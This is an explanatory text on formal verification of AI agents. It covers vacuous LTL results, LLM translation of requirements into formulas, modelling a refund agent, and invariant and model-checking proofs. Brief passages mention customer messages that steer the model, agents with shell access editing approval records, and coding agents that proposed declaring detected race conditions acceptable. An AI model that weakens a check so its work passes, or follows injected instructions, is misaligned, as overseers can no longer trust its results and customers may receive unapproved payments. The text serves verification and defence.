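A correct formula can also be true of a system for a useless reason. Suppose a developer tries to repair the refund agent and misspells "approved" in the code that reads the approval status. The agent now never leaves the check state, so it never pays a refund, and the model checker reports that G(refund → ok) is true.

Researchers call such a result vacuous. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling the software loops that run AI agents, credits Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem in temporal logic and finding an efficient way to detect it. Kupferman and Vardi later gave it a general definition. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and some part of the formula could be replaced with anything without changing that result.

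Nobody has to try every replacement. If the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, which is always either "true" or "false". For G(refund → ok) this gives two stronger formulas:

- Replacing ok with "false" gives G ¬refund: the agent never pays.
- Replacing refund with "true" gives G ok: the approval is always valid.

If the system satisfies either of them, it satisfies the original vacuously. The agent with the spelling mistake satisfies G ¬refund. For an agent that works, the model checker refutes G ¬refund by producing a run that contains a refund, and this run is also worth reading as an example of how the agent issues one.

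A quicker test checks only that the trigger, here refund, is reachable. This catches the spelling mistake but can miss other cases. For G(request → F reply), the stronger formulas are G ¬request and GF reply. If an agent messages its customers every morning, whether or not they have asked for anything, and the model counts each message as a reply, then the agent satisfies GF reply. The original formula is then vacuously true even though requests do arrive.

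According to *LASA* (2025), a paper on generating security requirements for computer chips, the full test takes at most about the time of an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula. The test gets harder when the part being replaced occurs several times, because there may then be no single hardest replacement.

The test also catches two of the mistakes in the first table. Replacing reply with "false" in F(request → reply) leaves F ¬request, which is true of any system whose every run has a moment without a request. Replacing ok with "false" in refund → ok leaves ¬refund, which means only that the agent doesn't start by paying a refund. The test doesn't catch F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund), because every part of that formula matters, even though it expresses a different requirement from the intended one. A vacuous result isn't always a mistake, since a company may want a rule about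 withdrawn approvals even if nobody can withdraw one in the current version.

Commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity. *Bounded Loops* points out that software for running AI agents usually does not. The requirement in such software is typically a handwritten gate, such as a command that must succeed or a set of tests that must pass. Such a gate can let an agent's work through because a wrong file name kept the tests from running.

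### Translation by language models

Because writing formulas is so error-prone, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate sentences into formulas and lets the user see where a translation went wrong. The model produces a formula and a list showing which phrase of the sentence became which part of the formula. The user corrects or deletes entries in the list, and the model translates the sentence again with the corrected entries in its prompt.

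Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. Using Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, the tool translated 16 of them (44.4 percent) correctly at the first attempt, and 31 (86.1 percent) after a user made corrections in up to three more rounds. The higher figure depends on having a user who can recognize the right answer. The model mistranslated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which would require the refund agent to pay in every state. It read "b must hold in the next two steps" as "b holds exactly two steps later", but the expert had meant "now or at the next step". At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous.

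Even the experts' answers need checking. For the sentence "not a holds at most two timestamps", the expected formula in the paper is equivalent to F(a ∧ X a). A run in which a is true at the first two timestamps and false forever after satisfies this formula but violates the sentence, because a is false at infinitely many timestamps.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in verifying AI agents, citing a range of 24.8 to 34.2 percent for semantically correct translations. Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower is for OpenAI's GPT-4o without training on the task, and the higher is for Google's Gemma 2 27B after such training. The models were translating into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes the starting situation and goal of a planning problem, rather than into LTL. The problems involved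 stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles. A significant share of the errors came from models not following the definitions in their prompt, for example by adding undefined object types. The range is therefore a poor guide to how well a current model writes LTL.

In the same experiment, 94.4 percent of GPT-4o's outputs described a problem that planning software could solve, but about 70 percent of all outputs would have led to a working plan for the wrong problem. Zuo and colleagues could detect this only because they had a correct version of every problem to compare with.

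Studies of LTL itself show the same gap. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests a system that combines a neural translator with automatic checks. Of its outputs, 93.7 percent were grammatical, and 86.2 percent also passed checks that the formula was satisfiable and not trivial. Only 27.8 percent were equivalent to the intended formula. General-purpose models did worse. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4 percent after seeing five examples, but all the general-purpose models tested date from 2024.

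Other results are far better. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that its system reproduced the expected formula exactly in about 95 percent of cases on three academic benchmarks, where the formulas are short and regular and use abstract placeholders. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models that had seen only a few examples came close to a perfect score on most of the requirements. The failures were concentrated in a few requirements. For one of these, several models often wrote the implication backwards. For the refund agent, this mistake would produce G(ok → refund), which requires a payment at every moment with a valid approval and allows payments without one. One requirement that the researchers had rated as hard was easy for the models because its wording closely matched the structure of LTL.

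Differences in sentence difficulty seem to explain much of the spread between 27.8 and 95 percent. On a benchmark of 1,475 formulas, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success declined as formulas became larger and more deeply nested and as sentences got longer. Help with a formula's syntax can also bring its meaning somewhat closer to what was intended. In *LTLGuard* (2026), small open models improved most in correctness when the software both forced them to follow LTL's grammar and showed them similar examples.

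All these scores come from comparing a translation with a formula that someone has already accepted as correct. An algorithm can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, but a company that asks a model for a formula has no second formula to compare it with. The company can test whether the formula is grammatical and whether any run satisfies it, but more than two thirds of the translations that passed such tests in *NeuroNL2LTL* were wrong.

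### A review procedure

The company can compare the formula with what people want to happen in particular cases. A review of G(refund → ok) could go as follows.

1. **Runs that must pass.** Before looking at the formula, someone who knows the business describes acceptable runs. In one, the agent pays with a valid approval and an employee withdraws the approval afterwards. In another, no approval ever comes and the agent never pays. These runs rule out formulas that are too strong, such as G ok.

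2. **Runs that must fail.** These should differ as little as possible from acceptable ones. One useful example has a proper payment first and an unapproved one later, because ¬refund W ok wrongly accepts it. Software can also work in the other direction and search for a formula that fits the examples, as the tool in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) does. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person only labels runs and answers questions in ordinary language. If two candidate formulas both fit all the examples so far, a program can look for a run that satisfies one and not the other, and the person can then decide whether that run is acceptable.

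3. **A vacuity check.** This needs a model of the system, so it comes later than the others. For the refund agent, it means confirming that neither G ¬refund nor G ok is true.

4. **A consistency check.** At least one run should satisfy all the requirements together. In the follow-up study by Greenman and colleagues, two respondents tried to describe a light that alternates between on and off by writing G(blue ∧ X ¬blue), which requires the light to be both on and off in the second state. Passing this check is a low bar, though. Some runs satisfy both G(refund → ok) and "every request leads to a payment", but no agent can guarantee both if the employees may refuse to approve.

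5. **A reader who did not write the formula.** The reader puts the formula into words and labels the example runs without seeing the author's labels. In the first study, people made fewer mistakes in reading formulas than in writing them, but they still made many, and the reader may share the author's misunderstanding of U. The labels are therefore more informative than the paraphrase, since "no refund until approval" is an equally natural description of the U and W versions.

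The meaning of G(refund → ok) also depends on when refund becomes true. The agent may send a payment order while the approval is valid, and the bank may carry it out an hour after someone has withdrawn the approval. This run breaks the rule if refund stands for the bank's payment, but not if it stands for the agent's order. The definition of refund belongs to the model of the system, not to the formula.

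## Modelling the agent, its tools and its users

A modeller has to make many decisions before anyone can prove anything, such as whether refund stands for the agent's order or the bank's payment. The modeller also has to decide what a state records, what counts as one indivisible step, what the environment may do, and what to leave out. The proof is about the model, so what it establishes about the real agent depends on these decisions.

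### What a state records

A state has to record everything the requirement mentions and everything that affects which steps can come next. The phase and ok are enough for G(refund → ok), but not for "each approval authorises at most one refund". In the six-state model, an approval can stay valid indefinitely while the agent pays on every third step, and no state records whether the agent has already used it. The modeller would need another variable, used, that becomes true when the agent pays and false when an employee grants the next approval.

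The number of states in a model grows quickly as variables are added. If the agent serves several customers at once, each with their own phase and approval, the model has 36 states for two customers and more than 60 million for ten. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) describes a TLA+ model of computers electing a leader, which has 38 states with three computers and more than a million with nine.

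A real agent's state also includes the conversation so far, because the language model's next output depends on it. There are too many possible conversations to enumerate, so the modeller normally leaves the text out of the formal model. The remaining state no longer determines the agent's next action, and the formal model therefore has to allow every action that some conversation could lead to.

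The modeller also has to separate facts from the agent's record of them. The variable ok is the current value in the company's files, while the agent has only the value it last read. Suppose a modeller works only from the agent's code, which sets a variable called approved to true when the agent reads a valid approval and resets it after the payment. G(refund → approved) is then true even in the run where an employee withdraws the approval, because the agent's copy doesn't change. The formula only means that the agent saw an approval at some point in the round, although it looks like the company's rule.

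### What counts as one step

Someone who thinks of a whole round as "the agent pays if there is an approval" might model the check, prepare and refund steps as a single step. That model has only two states, ok true and ok false, and the agent pays exactly when ok is true.

| What the modeller merges | States | Transitions | G(refund → ok) | Shortest run that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 12 | false | (check, ok true), (prepare, ok true), (refund, ok false) |
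| Prepare and refund | 4 | 8 | false | (check, ok true), (refund, ok false) |
| Check, prepare and refund | 2 | 4 | true | none |

The first two models have a step between reading the approval and paying, and an employee may withdraw the approval on that step. The last model has no such step, so the withdrawal can only come before the check or after the payment. The vacuity check from the previous section doesn't reveal the problem, because the two-state model does pay refunds and its approval isn't always valid.

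The two-state model is accurate for some software. For example, a payment system might read the approval and record the payment in one database transaction, a group of operations that the database carries out without allowing other changes in between. The model is wrong if the agent spends a minute drafting a letter after reading the approval and before recording the payment. When the modeller isn't sure, splitting the step is safer for a safety property, because the split model still includes the runs in which nobody interferes. However, the split model is larger and produces some false alarms about interruptions that can't happen.

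*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) mentions the granularity of concurrency as one of the critical details that ordinary design documents often leave out. Newcombe modelled a storage replication system at two levels of granularity, and came to understand it well enough to propose a change that greatly reduced the time needed to write data.

### What the environment may do

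Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, include the environment in their model. They specify the effects of network errors, disk errors, crashes, restarts, data-centre failures and actions by human operators, and check the design against every combination of these events. They also write down the design's assumptions, such as that a communication channel delivers messages unless it has failed.

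The refund agent's payment tool belongs to its environment. A simple model gives the tool two outcomes: the money arrives and the tool reports success, or no money arrives and the tool reports an error. A real payment service can also transfer the money and then lose the connection before it reports anything. An agent that tries again after a timeout will then pay twice. One could prove that the agent never pays a claim twice in the two-outcome model, but the proof would not rule out double payments with the real service.

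Customers can send any message, including one with instructions that the language model might follow. A formal model that omits the text of messages can represent this by letting the language model make any choice after any message. Each possibility that the modeller rules out adds an assumption to the proof.

### Leaving things out safely

Leaving out a detail is safe for proving safety if the model then allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Let α be the function that turns a state of the system into a state of the model by dropping the omitted details. The model has to meet two conditions:

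- If s is an initial state of the system, α(s) is an initial state of the model.
- If the system can go from s to s′, the model can go from α(s) to α(s′).

Every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the system then corresponds to a run α(s₀), α(s₁), α(s₂), … of the model. If α preserves the truth values of refund and ok, any payment without approval in the system's run also appears in the model's run. So if no run of the model contains such a payment, no run of the system does either.

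Dropping a variable may therefore mean adding transitions. Suppose the real agent leaves every refund above £500 to a human colleague. The six-state model does not record refund amounts, and it moves the agent from the check state to the prepare state whenever ok is true. To cover the real agent's behaviour, it also needs transitions that keep the agent in the check state despite a valid approval.

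The extra behaviour can produce *spurious* counterexamples, which are runs of the model that the system can't produce. If the company's database locks an approval against withdrawal while the agent is preparing a payment, the withdrawal in the third run of the refund agent can't happen. A model without that lock allows it, and the model checker will report the run. The engineers can try to reproduce the run on the real system. If the lock stops them, they add it to the model and check again.

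The same argument applies to liveness properties, but the runs the model adds often include one in which the agent makes no progress, so the proof fails. The argument doesn't apply to the CTL formula AG EF refund, because the path to a refund may exist only in the model.

If a model leaves out some of the system's behaviour and adds none, its counterexamples are real, but its proofs don't carry over to the system. A model of an election among three computers is an example, if the real system may have any number of them. Handwritten models often both omit and add behaviour, and then neither a proof nor a counterexample carries over without further work.

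### Two ways to model a language model

The more cautious way is to assume that the language model may choose any available action at any step. If it may move the refund agent from any phase to any other, each state has six successors, and the agent can go straight from check to refund without an approval. A better prompt can't rule this out, because the formal model doesn't include the prompt. The company has to change the software around the language model, for instance by having the payment tool read the approval and pay in one transaction, and refuse the request if the approval isn't valid. If refund now means that the tool pays, G(refund → ok) holds whatever the language model requests. The proof still holds if the company changes the prompt or the language model, or if a customer persuades the agent to request a payment it shouldn't.

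This works only if "any action" covers everything the agent can do. An agent with access to a command line may be able to edit the approval records or contact the bank directly. The model should include those actions, and the proof will then fail until someone removes the access.

However, such a model can't support any claim about competence. It allows a run in which the language model never replies to requests, so G(request → F reply) is false. A fairness condition could exclude that run only by assuming that the language model eventually replies.

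The Sensing & Reasoning Lab at Rutgers University uses this kind of nondeterminism for groups of agents that share resources. It models each decision point as a choice between branches, then uses TLC, the TLA+ model checker, to check for deadlocks and for locks that no agent releases. A repair agent edits the plan until the check passes, then the lab copies the verified plan into each agent's prompt. A monitor rejects operations on undeclared channels or resources, but the order of permitted operations seems to depend on the agents following their prompts, which language models can fail to do.

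The other way is to estimate from data how often the language model takes each action. Suppose the agent replies at the first opportunity in 40 percent of test conversations. If it has the same chance at each later step, regardless of what happened before, the probability of a reply within ten steps is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.994. This satisfies a requirement of at least 0.99, which we could never establish with the cautious model.

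This calculation assumes that the agent replies with a probability of 40 percent at each step, regardless of what happened before. The same 40 percent could come from two equally common kinds of conversation, one in which the agent replies with probability 0.8 at each step and one in which it never replies. The probability of a reply within ten steps would then be about one half. Even if the steps are independent, a new prompt that lowers the probability per step to 35 percent would lower the probability of a reply within ten steps to 0.987, which is too low to meet the requirement.

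Rare failures are difficult to measure. If the agent never requests an unapproved payment in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 conversations a day, that would be about 30 unapproved requests. The estimate also applies only to customers like those in the sample, so it may not cover a customer who finds a message that reliably misleads the agent and sends it every day.

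A modeller can combine the two by assigning probabilities to the language model's outputs, allowing the environment any behaviour, and calculating the worst case. This has limited benefit when the environment includes customers, because the language model's probabilities depend on the text of their messages, which the formal model omits. It seems more sensible to use the cautious model for rules such as G(refund → ok) and statistics for the quality of service, with new estimates whenever the language model, prompt or customer base changes.

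### What AWS found

Newcombe and colleagues give the best-known account of what design models can do in industry. AWS engineers had used TLA+ since 2011, on ten large systems by the time of the article. Some wrote in PlusCal, a notation that looks more like a programming language and translates automatically into TLA+. The article lists these results:

| System | Part modelled | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
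| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, and others in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Redistribution of data | 645 | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs, some needing up to 35 steps |
| EBS (disk storage) | Volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug because nobody checked liveness |
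| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One bug, and a verified optimization |

One of the DynamoDB bugs could have lost customers' data. Tim Rath, who had designed the mechanism, had already tested it with simulated failures, run it under heavy load for long periods and written informal proofs. The shortest run that exposed the bug had 35 steps. Rath is convinced that more conventional work would not have found it. The article includes no comparison group, but a test would be hard pressed to hit such a long sequence by chance. In another case, testing found a bug after months. An engineer then spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the model, and TLC found the same bug in seconds. TLC also showed that the bug could still occur by another route despite a fix the team had already reviewed.

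All of these were errors in designs. Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers usually ask how anyone knows that the code implements the verified design. Their own answer is "we do not know". They also could not predict from a model how a system would behave under overload, for example when a slow server causes clients to retry and the retries slow it further.

### Comparing the model with the running code

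*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes *trace validation*, a way to look for differences between a program and its specification. Programmers add code that records events while the program runs, and software merges the records into one file. TLC then checks whether the recorded sequence matches a run that the specification allows.

Suppose the refund agent's log contains check, prepare, refund, refund. The six-state model has no step from refund to refund, so the comparison fails at the fourth entry. Someone then has to find out whether the agent has a bug or the modeller forgot that it retries after a timeout.

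Abstraction is safe when every run of the system is also a run of the model. Trace validation tests this condition on a sample of runs. It gives no formal guarantee, because an unrecorded run may still differ. It also can't detect a model that allows too much, since a model that permits every sequence passes every comparison. An attempt to prove G(refund → ok) would fail on such a model, so the two checks are useful together.

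Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025) that many engineers had struggled with TLA+. Since 2019, AWS has developed P, a language for modelling a design as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write. The team eliminated several design bugs by modelling the change. In 2023 AWS added PObserve, a tool that checks logs from tests and live systems against the P specification.

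AWS also proves properties of implementations for some security-critical components. The team behind Cedar, a language for access permissions, did this for an implementation in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof support. It then ran this version alongside the production version in Rust and compared their answers. Another team directly proved properties of the Rust code that separates customers' virtual machines. Brooker and Desai also describe running design models as probabilistic simulations, which estimate response times and address some of the overload problems that the 2015 article left open.

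### Models written by language models

Writing a model used to take an engineer weeks, but language models can now produce one in minutes. Boris Cherny's September 2026 post, mentioned earlier, was about the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that Cherny had the language model Opus 5.5 formalize the code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of concurrent operations. Mészáros and colleagues specify that the language model formalized parts of the toolkit.

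Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, accept that the bugs are real. An engineer can reproduce a bug in the actual code, and once that's done, it doesn't matter whether the model that led to it was accurate. But the run doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct. The language model wrote its own interpretation of the code, which might leave out an error path or assume that two operations can't overlap. A proof about that interpretation wouldn't reveal such mistakes. The count of 16 also doesn't show how many bugs remain, or how many an ordinary code review would have found.

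Other experience suggests that inaccurate models are common. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes how a research team asked Claude to model the code of etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines using the Raft algorithm. The model passed TLC, but it resembled the specification in the original Raft paper and reflected little of etcd itself. Tolmach and Klaus report that on SysMoBench, the team's benchmark, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the code. *Review SysMoBench* notes that in one part of the benchmark, the instructions also list which actions to model and which to skip, so a person has already made some of the hardest decisions.

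Requirements can go wrong in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a translation system had to formalize the false statement "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion became provable, much as G(refund → ok) is provable of an agent that never issues refunds.

Repairs are risky too. The newsletter Computer Things reports that when TLC found a race condition, a coding agent would often suggest declaring race conditions acceptable. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to forbid withdrawals during prepare in the model, even though employees still make them in practice.

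Some newer tools include checks against such mistakes. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on for coding agents based on Cherny's method, deliberately introduces errors to see whether each property detects them. With the refund agent, one could delete the approval check, and a property that still passed would not be testing for approval. The tool also traces counterexamples to lines of source code, tries to reproduce them, and states the assumptions behind a successful check. Other tools work from execution traces. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026), a tool using Claude Sonnet 4.5 received traces of a small etcd program but no properties. It wrote a specification and an invariant, and TLC returned a counterexample that matched an open etcd issue filed after the language model's training data ended. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (November 2026) describes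 combining AI-written TLA+ models with trace validation for two production versions of Raft. Antithesis sells testing software, and the article presents the company's product as part of the method.

It is less clear how much the formal notation itself adds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 known bugs, most of them in data storage and compression software. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers also supplied the rule that the code was supposed to obey, it found 20 by review and 21 by proof. Knowing the right requirement therefore made far more difference than the choice between these two methods, though the experiment didn't test Lean or TLA+. Luu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6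 Astra* compares coding agents told to use particular techniques with agents given no such instructions. The instructions mostly made GPT-5.6 Sol's results worse. GPT-6 Astra used the techniques better, and some of them improved correctness somewhat at a higher cost, but the agents without instructions still did well.

Proving properties of the code itself makes a separate model of it unnecessary. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A similar proof could cover the refund agent's payment tool and the loop that calls the language model. The bank and the employees who grant approvals aren't in that code, so the theorem would still need a description of what they may do.

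## Proving that every run is safe

As it stands, the refund agent violates G(refund → ok), because an employee can withdraw the approval between the check and the payment. Suppose the company now locks a valid approval until the agent has paid. In LTL, the lock is the assumption

A = G(((check ∨ prepare) ∧ ok) → X ok)

If the approval is valid while the agent is in check or prepare, it is still valid one step later. Whether the lock works in practice depends on the environment. Here we determine only whether every run that satisfies A also satisfies G(refund → ok).

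There are infinitely many such runs, so nobody can inspect them one by one. Proof by invariant works by reasoning about single steps instead, and model checking works by searching the states that the runs pass through. The refund agent has only six such states.

A removes two of the model's twelve transitions: the one from (check, ok true) to (prepare, ok false) and the one from (prepare, ok true) to (refund, ok false).

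### Proof by invariant

Pnueli's 1977 paper already contained the basic principle, which is induction along the run. Manna, Anuchitanukul and colleagues (1994), in *STeP*, a report on Stanford's program for proving temporal properties, give it as a rule with three conditions. To prove G p, find a condition φ such that:

1. every initial state satisfies φ;
2. every step from a state that satisfies φ leads to a state that satisfies φ;
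3. every state that satisfies φ also satisfies p.

A φ that meets conditions 1 and 2 is an *inductive invariant*. The initial state of any run satisfies it, so the next state does too, and so does every later one. By condition 3, p is true throughout the run. None of the conditions contains a temporal operator or involves more than two neighbouring states, so ordinary logic is enough to check them.

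The table shows why using the requirement itself as φ fails for the refund agent, even with A.

| State | Satisfies refund → ok | Satisfies (prepare ∨ refund) → ok | Next states under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| check, ok true | yes | yes | (prepare, ok true) |
| check, ok false | yes | yes | (check, ok true), (check, ok false) |
| prepare, ok true | yes | yes | (refund, ok true) |
| prepare, ok false | yes | no | (refund, ok true), (refund, ok false) |
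| refund, ok true | yes | yes | (check, ok true), (check, ok false) |
| refund, ok false | no | no | (check, ok true), (check, ok false) |

The state (prepare, ok false) satisfies refund → ok because the agent isn't paying yet. One of its next states, (refund, ok false), violates the formula, so condition 2 fails. But no run under A reaches (prepare, ok false), so the failure shows only that refund → ok is too weak for the induction to work, not that the agent can make a bad payment.

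The remedy is to prove something stronger. Working backwards from the violation, we need to rule out (prepare, ok false), so we add the condition prepare → ok. Together with refund → ok, this gives

φ = (prepare ∨ refund) → ok

Four states satisfy φ, and under A they have six outgoing transitions in total. From (check, ok true), the agent moves to prepare with the approval still valid. From (check, ok false), it stays in check, where φ holds whatever the value of ok. From (prepare, ok true), it moves to refund, again with a valid approval, and from (refund, ok true), it returns to check. All six transitions preserve φ. The agent starts in check, so φ is true initially, and φ implies refund → ok, which completes the proof. Without A, the proof would fail at the step from (check, ok true) to (prepare, ok false). A run could take this step, because the agent can start in (check, ok true).

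Manna and colleagues use the same backward reasoning on Peterson's algorithm, which keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. A process that wants the resource raises a flag, writes its own number into a shared variable s, and waits until the other's flag is down or s contains the other's number. Suppose process 2 is using the resource, process 1 is waiting, and s is 2. Mutual exclusion holds in this state, but process 1 can violate it on the next step by starting to use the resource. No run reaches this state, so mutual exclusion is still an invariant, but it is not inductive. STeP derived the missing conditions automatically. One is that s is not 2 when process 1 is waiting and process 2 is using the resource. STeP also derived, from the program text, that each process's flag stays up while it waits for or uses the resource. Manna and colleagues add that the user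 more typically has to suggest a φ.

If p is an invariant, a suitable φ always exists, because "this state is reachable" meets all three conditions. For the refund agent under A, (prepare ∨ refund) → ok describes exactly the four reachable states. For a large system, nobody may be able to write an exact description, but φ can also include unreachable states as long as no step leads from them to a state outside φ. Manna and Pnueli (1995), in *Invariance*, identify finding φ as the creative step of the method.

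Proving that every run is safe can take a lot of work. Manna and Pnueli (1984), in *Adequate Proof Principles for Invariance and Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, needed ten auxiliary invariants to prove mutual exclusion for an algorithm with eight instructions per process. Each process updates a variable in two steps, then repeats the update. Without the repetition, both processes could enter their critical sections at once, because one could change its variable between the other's two steps.

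In return, the method can cover infinitely many states at once. In Manna and Pnueli's example, a counter y tracks the available units of a resource. A request takes a unit only if y > 0, and a release adds one. The condition y ≥ 0 is inductive because a request preserves it (y > 0 implies y − 1 ≥ 0) and so does a release (y ≥ 0 implies y + 1 ≥ 0). This argument holds however large y gets. If the refund agent serves many customers at once, each with their own phase and approval, checking the six transitions above is also enough to prove "for every customer, (prepare ∨ refund) → ok" for any number of customers.

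### Proving that something happens

An agent that never leaves check satisfies φ, so proving φ doesn't show that anyone gets paid. To prove liveness, the prover assigns each state a natural number, its *rank*, and shows that every step lowers the rank until the run reaches the goal. A natural number can't decrease forever, so every run reaches the goal.

The proof of G(ok → F refund) assigns rank 2 to (check, ok true), rank 1 to both prepare states and rank 0 to both refund states. Every state where ok is true has a rank, and each step from rank 2 or rank 1 lowers the rank by one. The agent therefore pays at most two steps after any state where ok is true. This proof doesn't use A, and the payment it guarantees may be unapproved.

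Ranks don't have to be natural numbers. They can come from any *well-founded* ordering, meaning one in which no sequence can descend forever. For example, they can be pairs of natural numbers, compared by their first entries, and by their second entries if the first are equal.

Requiring every step to lower the rank is too strict for concurrent programs. Manna and Pnueli show this with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. When a single process does all the subtracting, the sum of the numbers falls at every step and can serve as the rank. Suppose instead that one process may reduce only the first number and another only the second. If the scheduler picks the process whose number is smaller, the state stays the same, so its rank does too, however the rank is defined.

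Their solution needs only one process that makes progress at any given time. Until the goal is reached, the proof has to establish that

- no step raises the rank;
- while the rank stays the same, one particular "helpful" process lowers it whenever it moves;
- the helpful process is able to move.

Fairness then guarantees that the helpful process does move eventually. In the divisor program, it is the process whose number is larger.

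The same argument works for an environment that grants approvals. To prove GF refund, we give (check, ok false) rank 3. The agent may stay at rank 3 for a long time, but granting the approval lowers the rank to 2. This step remains possible for as long as the agent waits, so if we declare the step just, it eventually happens and the agent pays refunds infinitely often. The proof is valid, but it relies on the employees eventually approving.

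Safety proofs don't need fairness assumptions. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, point out that any safety property that holds under fair scheduling also holds under unfair scheduling. This is because any violation of a safety property occurs within a finite beginning of a run, and fairness never rules out a finite beginning. Liveness proofs usually depend on safety proofs, since they have to show that nothing goes wrong on the way to the goal.

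Owicki and Lamport also replace numbers with diagrams of facts of the form "P leads to Q", short for G(P → F Q). If P leads to R₁ or R₂, and R₁ and R₂ each lead to Q, then P leads to Q. For the refund agent, a check with a valid approval leads to prepare, and prepare leads to refund. Many people find such a chain easier to follow than a rank, though both serve the same purpose here.

### Model checking

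If a model has finitely many states, a program can do the whole search, and no one needs to find φ or a rank. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how SPIN, a widely used model checker, does this. SPIN checks G(refund → ok) in the following steps.

1. **Negate the formula.** The negation is F(refund ∧ ¬ok), which is true of exactly the runs that break the rule.

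2. **Turn the negation into an automaton.** A *Büchi automaton* is a finite machine that reads an infinite run one state at a time. Some of its own states are "accepting", and it accepts a run if it can read it in a way that visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton for F(refund ∧ ¬ok) needs only two states, which we can call "searching" and "found". While searching, it can read anything and keep searching. When it reads a payment without a valid approval, it can also move to found, which is accepting, and it stays there whatever it reads next.

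3. **Combine the automaton with the model.** Each state of the combination is a pair of one model state and one automaton state. A step is possible only if both parts can take it, so an accepting path through the combination is a run of the model that breaks the rule.

4. **Search for an accepting cycle.** This is a cycle that passes through an accepting state and that the combination can reach from its start.

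Looking for cycles is enough because there are only finitely many pairs. A path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit one of them twice, and the part between the two visits is a cycle. Conversely, repeating such a cycle forever produces a run that breaks the rule. So if the model has any counterexample, it has one made of a finite beginning followed by a loop, which a program can print.

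For a safety property like this one, the cycle search is unnecessary. Once the automaton has moved to found, it accepts every continuation, so the checker only has to look for a reachable state in which the agent pays without approval. It can do so in layers, starting from the initial states and adding all new states that are one step further away:

| Steps from the start | New states without A | New states with A |
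|---|---|---|
| 0 | (check, ok true), (check, ok false) | (check, ok true), (check, ok false) |
| 1 | (prepare, ok true), (prepare, ok false) | (prepare, ok true) |
| 2 | (refund, ok true), (refund, ok false) | (refund, ok true) |
| 3 | none | none |

Without A, all six states are reachable, including (refund, ok false). The shortest violations have three states, and one of them is the familiar run (check, ok true), (prepare, ok true), (refund, ok false). With A, only four states are reachable, and none is bad. The search has covered every state that a run can contain under A, so G(refund → ok) is true of every such run, however long.

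A search in layers always finds a shortest counterexample. SPIN normally follows one path as deep as it can before trying another, so it may return a longer counterexample.

Checking a liveness property requires the cycle search. The negation of F refund is G ¬refund, and its automaton has one accepting state that can read anything except a refund. The model can stay in (check, ok false) indefinitely, which is an accepting cycle of length one, so the checker reports the run in which nobody ever approves anything. For G(ok → F refund), an accepting run of the negation's automaton would need a valid approval from which point no refund is ever paid. The agent always pays within two steps of a valid approval, so there is no accepting cycle and the formula is true, as the ranks also showed.

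In *Checking That Finite State Concurrent Programs Satisfy Their Linear Specification* (1985), Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli showed that the time needed for checking grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula. The exponential growth comes from the automaton in the method above, whose number of states can double with each additional symbol. This is often acceptable because most formulas are short, but it is still a reason to build A into the model by deleting two transitions instead of checking the longer formula A → G(refund → ok), which gives the same answer.

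### State explosion

The linear part is the bigger problem in practice, because the model grows exponentially with the number of components. If ten customers' refunds all move independently at each step, each combined state has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 successors, so the refund agent's 60 million states have about 62 billion transitions. With twenty customers, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ states, and a program that examined a million states per second would need about 116 years to check them all. Even with A, which leaves four reachable states per customer, it would need almost 13 days.

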